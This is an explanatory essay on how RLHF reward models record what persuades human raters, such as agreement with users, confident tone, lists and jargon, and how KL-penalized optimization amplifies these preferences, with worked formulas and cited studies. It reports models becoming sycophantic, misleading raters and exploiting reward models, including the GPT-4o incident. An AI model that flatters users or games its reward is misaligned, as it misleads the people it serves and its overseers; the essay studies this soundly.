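# Reward models as records of what persuades human raters, and how optimization amplifies that record

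## How training on human comparisons works, and the argument in outline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers and pick the better one, a separate model called the reward model learns to predict their picks, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the method to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Developers later applied it to text, where it became a common way to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions.

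A reward model learns from what people chose, whatever made them choose it. If people prefer answers that sound confident or agree with the user, then confidence or agreement can raise the score. The worry is that training a language model to maximize this score turns the raters' mild preference into a strong tendency in the model.

### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks a language model, "Since the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, how wide must it be?" The model gives every possible answer some probability, and the software draws an answer from that distribution. The literature calls the distribution a policy, and the base policy is the policy before any optimization against a reward model. One draw might be Answer A, which accepts the premise and says confidently that the wall stands out because it is so wide. Another might be Answer B, which points out that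 nobody can see the wall from the Moon and that it is mostly less than ten metres wide.

A rater reads two answers and picks one, and that judgment is a comparison. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to make comparisons for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. To save time, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. Raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the data contain a good deal of disagreement.

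The reward model is a neural network, usually a language model with a new output layer, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, turns two such numbers into a prediction:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If raters pick A over B 60% of the time, the best-fitting lead for A is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

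The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. A score therefore predicts how an answer would fare against other answers to the same prompt, and no fixed score means "good".

A reward model's predictions carry over to raters it wasn't trained on. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in their training data and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. Most of what the models learned was common to the raters. Developers want this, but a weakness the raters share would carry over just as well.

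Next the developers freeze the reward model's weights and optimize the policy. In the reinforcement-learning version, the policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (often proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the raters' judgment entered only through the frozen reward model's scores. Developers can collect new comparisons and repeat the process, but most of the comparisons in that project came from policies not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

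Developers usually restrain the policy as well. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, subtracted a penalty for moving away from the base policy, both to keep the answers varied and to keep them close to the kind of text on which the reward model had trained. The policy then maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ base policy)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each answer the new policy produces, we calculate how many times more probable it is than under the base policy and take the natural logarithm of that ratio. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the new policy's answers, measured in nats. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart, and if every answer a policy gives has become e times (about 2.7 times) more probable than before, it has moved 1 nat. The factor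 β is the optimization strength, so a larger β means stronger optimization for high reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this convention. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues instead multiply the penalty by β, so a larger β means weaker optimization.

Best-of-n is a simpler way to use a reward model and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It draws n answers from the base policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Its KL divergence from the base policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for 16 draws and 3.2 nats for 64. In the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, reinforcement learning moved much further than this from the base policy.

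### Quality, approval and score

Every answer in this pipeline has a quality (how correct or useful it is), a level of rater approval, and a reward-model score. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish, for tasks with checkable answers, between what experts conclude with no time limit, what individual people conclude in a few minutes, and the automatic reward that replaces human judgment during training.

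*Rater error* is the gap between what raters approve of and what is correct or useful. *Model error* is the gap between the reward model's score and what raters would approve of. If hurried raters prefer the confident answer about the Great Wall and the reward model correctly predicts that preference, the error is entirely rater error. It is entirely model error if raters prefer the correction but the reward model scores the confident answer higher, perhaps because few comparisons involved false premises.

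A programming experiment by Wen and colleagues gives rough measurements of the two gaps. Their raters judged programs largely by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers built an automatic reward that accepted any program able to pass the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one rater's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49. Both the reward and the raters passed programs that fail on hard cases, largely because they relied on a few easy tests. The reward was a hand-built rule rather than a model fitted to comparisons, but it shows that model error can be small while rater error is large.

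More comparisons or a larger reward model can reduce model error but not rater error, since a perfect copy of the raters includes their mistakes. Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF, calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a phrase that fits the two gaps. Wen and colleagues argue that people can reject an answer that fools only the reward model once they recognize it as bad, but an answer that exploits the raters' weaknesses is harder to catch.

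OpenAI's sycophancy incident of April 2025 looks at least partly like rater error. The company released an update to GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning it tended to affirm whatever users believed or wanted to hear, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, the update's training used a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people in side-by-side trials preferred the new model. Expert testers had said that it felt off. If the only fault had been that the reward model imitated users poorly, users would probably not have preferred the new model.

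Calling a rater wrong requires a standard other than the raters' own judgment, and that standard is sometimes shaky. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgment. They recalled that labelers in an earlier project had approved summaries the researchers considered fairly poor, which counts as rater error only if the researchers were right. Ouyang and colleagues say only that their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a particular group of people, mostly their labelers and themselves. On matters of taste, there may be no standard beyond such preferences. The clearest evidence of rater error therefore comes from questions with known answers.

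### The argument as four claims

Call a property of an answer a persuasive feature if it raises approval without making the answer better. The argument then runs:

1. Human comparisons reflect persuasive features as well as quality.
2. The reward model learns both.
3. Once frozen, the reward model does not mark a persuasive feature down when the policy overuses it.
4. The optimized policy therefore shows the feature to a degree that exceeds anything in the human data.

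These can fail separately, so it helps to know what would count against each.

The claim about comparisons requires a bias that many raters share. Carelessness is not enough, because random answers add noise without favouring any style. Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. A shared bias does not average out, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that checking agreement between raters will not remove it. To test the claim directly, researchers could give raters pairs of answers equal in substance but different in tone, format or agreement with the user. If raters split evenly, the claim is wrong. It is also wrong about any feature that turns out to be useful. A numbered list, for example, may win approval because it is easier to follow.

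A reward model can be expected to learn whatever sways raters, because the data record which answer they picked but not why, and any feature that helps predict the pick lowers the training loss. The claim would be refuted if adding or removing a feature known to affect raters, in otherwise identical answers, did not change the score. The bias need not appear on every prompt. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user had pushed a wrong answer or challenged the model's own. For roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected them.

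Part of the claim about freezing holds by construction, because the reward depends only on one prompt and one answer. If ten thousand answers open with the same compliment, each gets the score it would have received alone, whereas a person reading them in a row would soon tire of the compliment. How reward models score an answer more flattering than any in the comparisons has to be tested. The claim would fail if they generally penalized the extra flattery, or if adding fresh comparisons during training made no difference to the policy's behaviour.

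Christiano and colleagues tried something close to the second of these tests. Their reward model normally kept learning from new comparisons as the agent improved. When they used only comparisons from the beginning of training, agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they kept up extremely long volleys. The labels in this test came from the game's true score, not from people, so the failure came entirely from model error. New comparisons should help less against rater error, because raters who liked flattery the first time may well approve it again. The KL penalty slows the drift, but it applies to every departure from the base policy, including improvements.

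The last claim could mean that the policy uses the feature more often than the human data did or, in a stronger reading, that it uses the feature more intensely than any single example. Best-of-n can support only the weaker reading, since the base policy could have written every answer it returns. Eisenstein and colleagues found lists in about 8% of the answers in their helpfulness comparisons and in roughly 50% of answers after reinforcement learning. But the preferred and rejected answers contained lists at about the same rate, so there is no obvious sign that raters preferred lists, and model error may explain the increase. Summary length fits the argument better, because raters preferred slightly longer summaries and optimization doubled the length. The claim would fail for a given feature if the optimized policy stayed within the range of the answers that raters had preferred.

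Even if all four claims are true, the optimized text could leave readers unmoved, because the policy might have found features that raise the score but have no effect on people. Wen and colleagues hypothesize that if people fall for rhetorical arguments, the reward learned from their judgments may have the same flaw, and a policy that exploits it will also mislead people. This hypothesis nearly summarizes the whole argument, but their experimental support for it is disputed because ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* finds serious faults in the set-up.

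The argument has no single founding paper, and its parts come from literatures with different aims. In the literature on overoptimization, Coste, Anwar and colleagues observe in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that optimizing a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score but does not always improve results by the true standard. Their experiments concern model error, because they use a larger reward model in place of human judgment. More theoretical work treats rater error as the result of people seeing only part of what a system did. In the AXRP interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons describes a measure of how far a person overestimates what happened, and uses it to compare a trained policy with an ideal one.

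Shapira and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the evidence on sycophancy was still mostly observational, and that nobody had fully traced how human comparisons lead to a biased reward and then to a policy that amplifies the bias. They trace this process for one feature, agreement with a user's false belief. Their proofs assume unlimited comparison data and exact optimization. These assumptions isolate rater error well, but they leave out most of the error that a real reward model would add.

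## What raters respond to, and how a reward model records it

### What sways the raters

When two answers are otherwise similar, raters tend to pick the one that agrees with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this tendency in hh-rlhf, a collection of crowdworkers' comparisons that Anthropic used in training its assistants. They sampled 15,000 pairs of answers from the part of the collection about helpfulness. GPT-4 then compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, more authoritative or closer to what the user believed. A feature has the value +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if the two are level. A logistic regression then fits a weight α to each feature φ:

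P(rater prefers A) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of named features in place of the difference between two scores. Each weight estimates how much one feature affects raters' preferences when the two responses are equal on the other 22. The regression was Bayesian. It started by assuming that effects were small and equally likely to help or hurt, then adjusted the weights away from zero based on the data.

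The fitted weights predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, close to the roughly 72% that a 52-billion-parameter reward model predicted after training on the same comparisons. Even the strongest feature changed an answer's chance of winning by only about 6 percentage points, from 50% to about 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, even when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or dropped other features from the regression. In some of these reruns, an authoritative tone had a larger effect. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances.

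The regression separates rhetoric from quality only as far as GPT-4's labels do. If agreeable answers were also better in some way that none of the 23 features describes, the regression would attribute that advantage to agreement. The agreement feature also covers both answers that repeat a user's prejudice and answers that serve the user well by respecting a stated preference, such as a wish for vegetarian recipes.

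Questions with known answers avoid much of this problem. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who held one of them. One reply convincingly agreed with the user, and the other corrected the user and explained the mistake. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. The study did not select raters who held the misconceptions themselves, so personal flattery probably does not explain why they sometimes preferred the reply that agreed. More likely, they could not tell which reply was right.

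The test was hard because the researchers chose each agreeing reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 drafts. Ordinary comparisons rarely include replies this polished. They also warn that a few of the misconceptions they tested may be true.

An assertive tone makes raters less likely to notice factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, another rated its overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive it sounded. A change of tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the researchers checked 300 of the examples for each type of error themselves.

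The crowdworkers missed factual errors that the authors found, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written with no instruction about tone, while the authors found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The authors admit that their own checks are not strictly unbiased, but comparing the crowdworkers' judgments with a separate estimate of correctness gives more direct evidence of rater error than the hh-rlhf regression does.

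Hosking and colleagues suggest that raters look for shortcuts, since checking a fact takes more effort than noticing fluent or complex language. Their results fit this explanation. Factual errors lowered overall quality ratings much less than refusals to answer did. When the researchers swapped in an answer to a different request, raters correctly marked it down for irrelevance, but they also marked it down for factual errors, although its facts were no less accurate than before. Raters' general impression of an answer seems to affect how they judge its details.

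Assertiveness and rated quality correlated at 0.68 in this study. The correlation alone is weak evidence that assertiveness raises ratings, because a good answer may simply come across as more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also offer what they call preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality, but the models differ in many other ways that could account for this.

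### Newer data and its disagreements

Both of these studies began with a list of features that the researchers suspected mattered to raters. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found the features in the data instead. They converted each answer into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one vector from the other to represent how two answers differ. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each input with a few recurring patterns, found 32 patterns in these differences, about four of which apply to a typical pair. A language model described each pattern in words, and a regression estimated how much each pattern changes an answer's win rate when the difference in length stays fixed.

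The researchers applied the method to seven datasets. One came from LMArena, a site where users vote between answers from different models. There, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31 points. In hh-rlhf, another of the datasets, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the win rate by 14 points.

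Other preferences reversed between datasets. Reddit users favoured definitive, unqualified answers by 8 points. In PRISM, where raters often discussed contested topics such as abortion and religion, answers that asserted definitive opinions lost 8 points compared with neutral ones. A critical stance that stressed negative consequences did well on Reddit and badly in Community Alignment, a dataset built around conversations about values. Confidence therefore seems to help when someone wants advice and to hurt when they want a fair account of a dispute.

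These figures show what correlates with winning, and the paper acknowledges that the causes are uncertain. The analysis excluded questions with objectively correct answers and controlled for length, but it did not measure whether an answer was good. An uncertain answer in hh-rlhf may lose because it sounds unsure or because it is unhelpful.

A correlation in raters' choices can give a false picture of their tastes. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, even though 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centre or left. The researchers read the examples and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the users had asked. The raters were probably rejecting answers that went off topic, but a reward model can still learn to penalize sustainability itself.

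### From a 60% preference to a score

Take pairs of answers that are equal in every respect except that one sounds confident, and suppose the confident version wins 60% of the comparisons. Let g be the lead in score that the reward model gives it. The average training loss on these pairs is

L(g) = −0.6 log σ(g) − 0.4 log σ(−g)

The slope of this function is σ(g) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest at a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. The loss is 0.693 with no lead and 0.673 with a lead of 0.405. The improvement is only about 3%, but training minimizes the loss, so it still pushes the lead toward 0.405. By the same formula, a 56% win rate, like that of the strongest features in hh-rlhf, corresponds to a lead of about 0.24.

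A larger advantage in quality outweighs confidence's lead of 0.405. Suppose a correct answer has a lead of 0.8 over an incorrect one, which corresponds to winning 69% of the time. If the incorrect answer is the confident one, the correct answer's lead falls to 0.395 and its predicted win rate to 60%. But wherever an advantage in quality is worth less than 0.405, the reward model scores the confident, worse answer higher. When two answers differ only in confidence, it always scores the confident one higher, even though the raters were divided 60 to 40.

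This example assumes that a reward model can detect every relevant difference between two answers, but some differences are much easier to detect than others. Bold text is visible on the page, while checking a historical claim requires knowledge the model may lack. The model can therefore give an easily detected cue more weight than raters did, or at least more weight relative to other cues.

To see how, suppose raters pick the correct answer over an incorrect one 75% of the time. A reward model that could always tell which answer was correct would give it a lead of ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. Now suppose the reward model can identify the correct answer only 60% of the time. The answer that it identifies as correct wins with probability

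0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55

and the best-fitting lead drops to ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If tone varies independently of correctness, the confident tone, which the network detects every time, keeps its full 0.405. Confidence now has twice the weight of apparent correctness, even though the raters cared much more about correctness.

Things get worse if the cue and quality go together in the data. Imagine raters who have no taste for confidence whatever and choose the correct answer 75% of the time. In pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, suppose that the more confident answer is the correct one in 70% of cases. It then wins with probability

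0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60

When raters prefer the confident answer in 60% of comparisons, a reward model that cannot check facts will give confidence a lead of 0.405, whether the raters like confidence for its own sake or are choosing accurate answers that tend to be confident. In the first case, the lead reproduces a rater error. In the second, it is a useful guess about quality, but it becomes a model error once confident answers stop being more accurate than others.

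Reward models can also prefer a wrong answer when they are able to identify the right one. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. It included only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion. With the suggestion added, the models scored agreement with it above the correct answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The networks still had whatever they use to identify the right answer, but the user's suggestion outweighed it.

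### Is the reward model a copy of the raters?

We can tell whether a reward model reproduces, understates or exaggerates a bias by comparing its scores with people's choices on the same answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewritten versions, rather than a rewritten answer with an original, reduces the chance that a side effect of rewriting explains the difference. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers scored the same pairs with four reward models trained on the Skywork collection of comparisons, which combines several earlier datasets.

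How closely reward models match human raters depends on the feature. The reward models favoured jargon and vagueness much more often than people did, and disagreed with the majority of the human judges on more than half of the pairs. People and reward models chose responses with lists at about the same rate, and reward models chose sycophantic responses slightly less often than people did. Averaged over the five features, a feature's presence had a weak negative correlation with human choices (−0.12) and a moderate positive one with the reward models' choices (+0.36). Bharadwaj and colleagues describe this as models magnifying subtle patterns in the data. For jargon and vagueness, however, the reward models seem to reverse the human preference more than magnify it.

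Such win rates count how often the reward model gives one version the higher score, whatever the size of the difference, much as Shapira and colleagues counted the prompts on which agreement scored higher on average. In the earlier example, raters prefer confidence 60% of the time. A reward model that recorded this perfectly would score the confident version 0.405 higher in every pair, and so would favour it in 100% of pairs. Comparing that with the human rate of 60% would make the model seem to exaggerate the preference greatly, even though it is accurate. A direct test of exaggeration would compare the size of the score gap with the log-odds of the human votes.

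In a sample of the Skywork training data, when only one of two answers had list formatting, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time. The higher rate does not by itself show amplification, because a reward model that gave lists a constant advantage would also produce an increase like this. The newly recruited judges also preferred lists about as often as the reward models did. In the natural data, lists appeared alongside many other differences between the answers, which probably hid part of the raters' preference for lists.

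The results for jargon and vagueness are harder to attribute to chance differences among judges. If a reward model always favoured the version that most raters prefer, the majority of three judges drawn from those raters would sometimes disagree with it, but the chance of this would be less than half for each pair. Disagreement on more than half of the pairs is therefore evidence of model error, although having only 100 pairs per feature leaves some uncertainty.

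Jargon is another cue that may get credit for the quality that accompanies it. In the training sample, an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time, perhaps because people who know a subject tend to use its vocabulary. When rewriting added jargon but no knowledge, human judges liked the answers less, while the reward models still scored them higher. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that this gap arises partly because a feature stands out more to human judges when nothing else differs between the answers.

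A reward model can match the raters' overall rate and still disagree with them on many individual pairs. People chose the sycophantic version in about half of the pairs, and the reward models did so at a similar rate, but the two disagreed on 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from two independent coin tosses. The human result gives no sign that the judges favored this kind of flattery on balance. The rewritten answers praised the user openly, with phrases like "your insightful question", and such praise may put people off when they see it next to a plain answer. The judges were also recruited separately from the people who labeled the training data (for four of the five features, through the recruitment site Prolific), so their tastes may differ.

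A reward model's biases can be measured even without a human comparison. Fein and colleagues compared plain answers with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Hedging a correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, because they more often scored an incorrect but direct answer above it. When both answers were wrong, all five models favoured the direct one. The researchers also labelled answers as low, medium or high confidence. The correlation between the label that scored best and the answer's correctness ranged from about zero to 0.35.

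These tests measure reward models against how a good one ought to behave, so a strong penalty for hedging might still reflect raters who dislike hedging just as strongly. The regression on hh-rlhf by Movva and colleagues at least points in the same direction, with a 14-point loss for uncertain or deflecting answers, but it used different data and did not isolate a hedging phrase.

Some newer reward models depart from human raters' preferences on length. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that winning answers on LMArena averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. An older reward model tested by Fein and colleagues also favored long answers, but several newer ones penalized verbosity so heavily that they scored short incorrect answers above long correct ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.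 A reward model in use therefore reflects both what raters chose and how its developers altered the comparisons.

The language model that a developer starts from also affects the reward model's bias. Three of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested came from the same training pipeline but started from different language models. They favored the user's wrong suggestion in 24%, 31% and 43% of cases. The question sets differed because each included only questions that the model could otherwise answer, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, if the comparisons alone determined the bias, we would expect the figures to be closer.

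Fein and colleagues found another bias with no obvious counterpart in the raters. Rewards rose or fell slightly with how typical an answer's wording was of a particular language model compared with others. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but for some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4. Raters may have preferred those models' answers for good reasons, and the reward models may have learned to recognize the wording, but the measurements don't show whether this happened.

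### How little data it takes

A small number of comparisons can give a reward model a strong preference for a format. Zhang and colleagues started with comparisons labeled by GPT-4 and removed every pair containing bold text or lists. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in format, always marking the formatted version as the winner. They tested each trained reward model on 200 new pairs per format, which again differed only in formatting.

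| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

The columns come from separate experiments, one for each format. The researchers report a base set of 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is about 500 pairs.

The experiment shows that a few hundred consistent examples are enough to teach a reward model a preference when nothing in the data contradicts them. Lists won every added pair and appeared in no others, so the model did not turn a small bias into a large one. It favoured lists in 77.5% of test pairs, compared with 100% in the training data. Because the paired answers were otherwise identical, the network could reduce its loss on them only by giving weight to the format. A real group of raters would rarely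 be so consistent, and their other comparisons would often include formatted answers that lost.

In the first row of the table, with every example of bold text removed, the reward model still favoured bold in 57.5% of pairs. This preference cannot have come from comparisons about bold text. It may have come from Llama 3, which Zhang and colleagues used to build the reward model and which already tends to write in bold and lists.

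The labels in this experiment, like those in much other preference data, were not human. Zhang and colleagues found that both GPT-4 and people favoured longer answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, but GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but people did not. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, language models acting as judges chose sycophantic answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Anthropic trained the reward model for Claude 2 on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. A reward model trained partly on AI labels also records what sways the language models that produced them.

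That reward model shows how one score can reflect both truthfulness and persuasiveness. Sharma and colleagues found that, on the 266 misconceptions, it scored the convincing sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare correction gave no explanation, so a rater could reasonably find it unhelpful. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic replies, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

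The researchers then began each conversation with an added exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. With this addition, the same reward model selected less sycophantic answers. Its weights had not changed, so they must already have held information about truthfulness that the score did not fully reflect under the ordinary prompt. Even without the added exchange, using the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 ordinary answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured.

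It is therefore fair to call a reward model a copy of raters' preferences for some features, such as the Skywork models' preference for lists. The word fits poorly for jargon, which those models favoured much more than people did, and for length, where developers reversed the preference. It is most accurate in the ideal case, with plenty of data and a network that can detect what raters saw.

### What even a perfect record would lack

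A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, so it averages over the people who made the comparisons. If confident answers win 60% of comparisons, every rater might lean slightly toward them, or 60% of raters might always prefer them and 40% never. The fitted difference in score is 0.405 either way, but in the second case, favoring confident answers will consistently give a large minority answers they dislike.

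Movva and colleagues found this kind of disagreement over formatting in Community Alignment. The dataset strongly favours bullet points over paragraphs, with a penalty of 48 percentage points for paragraphs, but they estimate that 18% of the raters prefer paragraphs. No other feature divided raters as much. A reward model trained on all of the comparisons together can't match its scores to a rater's preference unless something in the prompt indicates that preference.

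Developers often combine several datasets, and opposite preferences can then cancel out. Flippant jokes raised an answer's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in hh-rlhf. If jokes won 55% of comparisons in one half of a combined dataset and lost 55% in the other, the average lead would be zero, and the score would be the same as if nobody cared about jokes. But a reward model also reads the prompt, so it may learn to tell a Reddit-style question from a request for serious advice and score jokes differently in each, provided the prompts differ enough to reveal the audience.

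The comparisons also contain no information about features that never differ between the two answers in a pair. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. If both answers are equally flattering, the rater's choice doesn't show how much the flattery pleased them. In the regression formula, the feature's value is then zero, so its weight has no effect.

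What a dataset can measure depends heavily on how its answers were generated. PRISM drew answers from 21 language models, with settings that encouraged variety, so the answers differ in tone, style and willingness to engage with the question. Community Alignment used a single model, prompted to give four answers expressing diverse values. Those answers differ in what they recommend but have a fairly consistent style, so they can reveal much less about how tone affects people, even though both datasets gave raters the same instructions for starting conversations.

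Some persuasive techniques will be missing from the comparisons. If no answer tried to make the reader feel guilty, the data will contain no record of the raters' weakness for such appeals. The reward model will still score an answer that does this, because it scores any text it receives. That score will depend on how the network generalizes from other answers and on the language model it started from.

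## How optimization turns a slight preference into a dominant habit

Suppose raters prefer the confident version of an answer in 60% of comparisons, and the reward model has no model error. It scores the confident version 0.405 higher, exactly as this preference implies. A policy trained against these scores can still end up sounding confident in nearly every answer. The training objective causes this increase, and we can calculate its size.

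### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_base(y))

Both sums run over all possible answers y. The first is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the base policy. The policy that maximizes this expression is

π*(y) = π_base(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

where Z = Σ π_base(y) exp(β r(y)) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

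A short proof appears in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026). Taking the logarithm of the formula and rearranging gives r(y) = (1/β) [log(π*(y) / π_base(y)) + log Z]. If we put this expression for r(y) into the objective, it becomes

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π is π*.

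*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus, using the opposite convention for β. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. A high-scoring answer therefore becomes more probable until the growing penalty for overusing it cancels its score advantage.

Each factor in the formula has a simple job. The base probability π_base(y) is the starting point, and an answer that the base policy could never produce stays at zero however well it would score. The factor exp(β r(y)) is the weight that the reward adds. Dividing by Z has no effect on how two answers compare, so it drops out when we take the ratio of their probabilities:

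π*(A) / π*(B) = π_base(A) / π_base(B) × [exp(r(A) − r(B))]^β

Under the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r(A) − r(B)) is the odds that raters pick A over B. For a 60% preference, those odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Training multiplies the base policy's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power β.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a belief update, with the base policy as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. This helps explain why the effect is so strong. A witness who is right 60% of the time justifies multiplying the odds of a claim by 1.5, and ten independent witnesses who agree justify doing so ten times. With β = 10, the policy shifts as much as ten such witnesses would justify, although the raters supplied only one 60% preference.

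The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s, and adds that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

### From one answer in ten to almost nine in ten

Suppose 10% of the base policy's answers sound confident, and confident and unconfident answers are otherwise equally good. The odds of a confident answer are then 1 to 9. With β = 10, training multiplies those odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, which raises them to about 6.4 to 1. About 86.5% of answers now sound confident.

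| β | Odds multiplied by | Confident answers | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 46% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 58 | 86.5% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 99.7% | 2.3 |

The KL divergence stays small because the base policy already sounds confident in one answer out of ten. Making every answer confident would make each of those answers ten times more probable, for a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. At β = 10, the average score rises by 0.31 and the penalty is 0.16, so the change increases the objective.

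Raters gain little from this change. Confident answers have become more than eight times as common, but raters prefer the optimized policy's answer to the base policy's only about 58% of the time, 8 percentage points above an even split. Although the optimized answer is more confident in most pairs, raters care about confidence only slightly.

Best-of-n can have a similar effect. If the reward tracks only confidence and each draft has a 10% chance of being confident, the best of 16 drafts will be confident with probability 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. A 51% rater preference for confidence gives the same result as a stronger one, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

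Real scores also depend on many other qualities, which weaken the effect of best-of-n considerably. Suppose these qualities vary independently of confidence and spread the scores in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The top draft then usually scores highest because of those qualities, and best-of-16 raises the share of confident answers only to about 18%.

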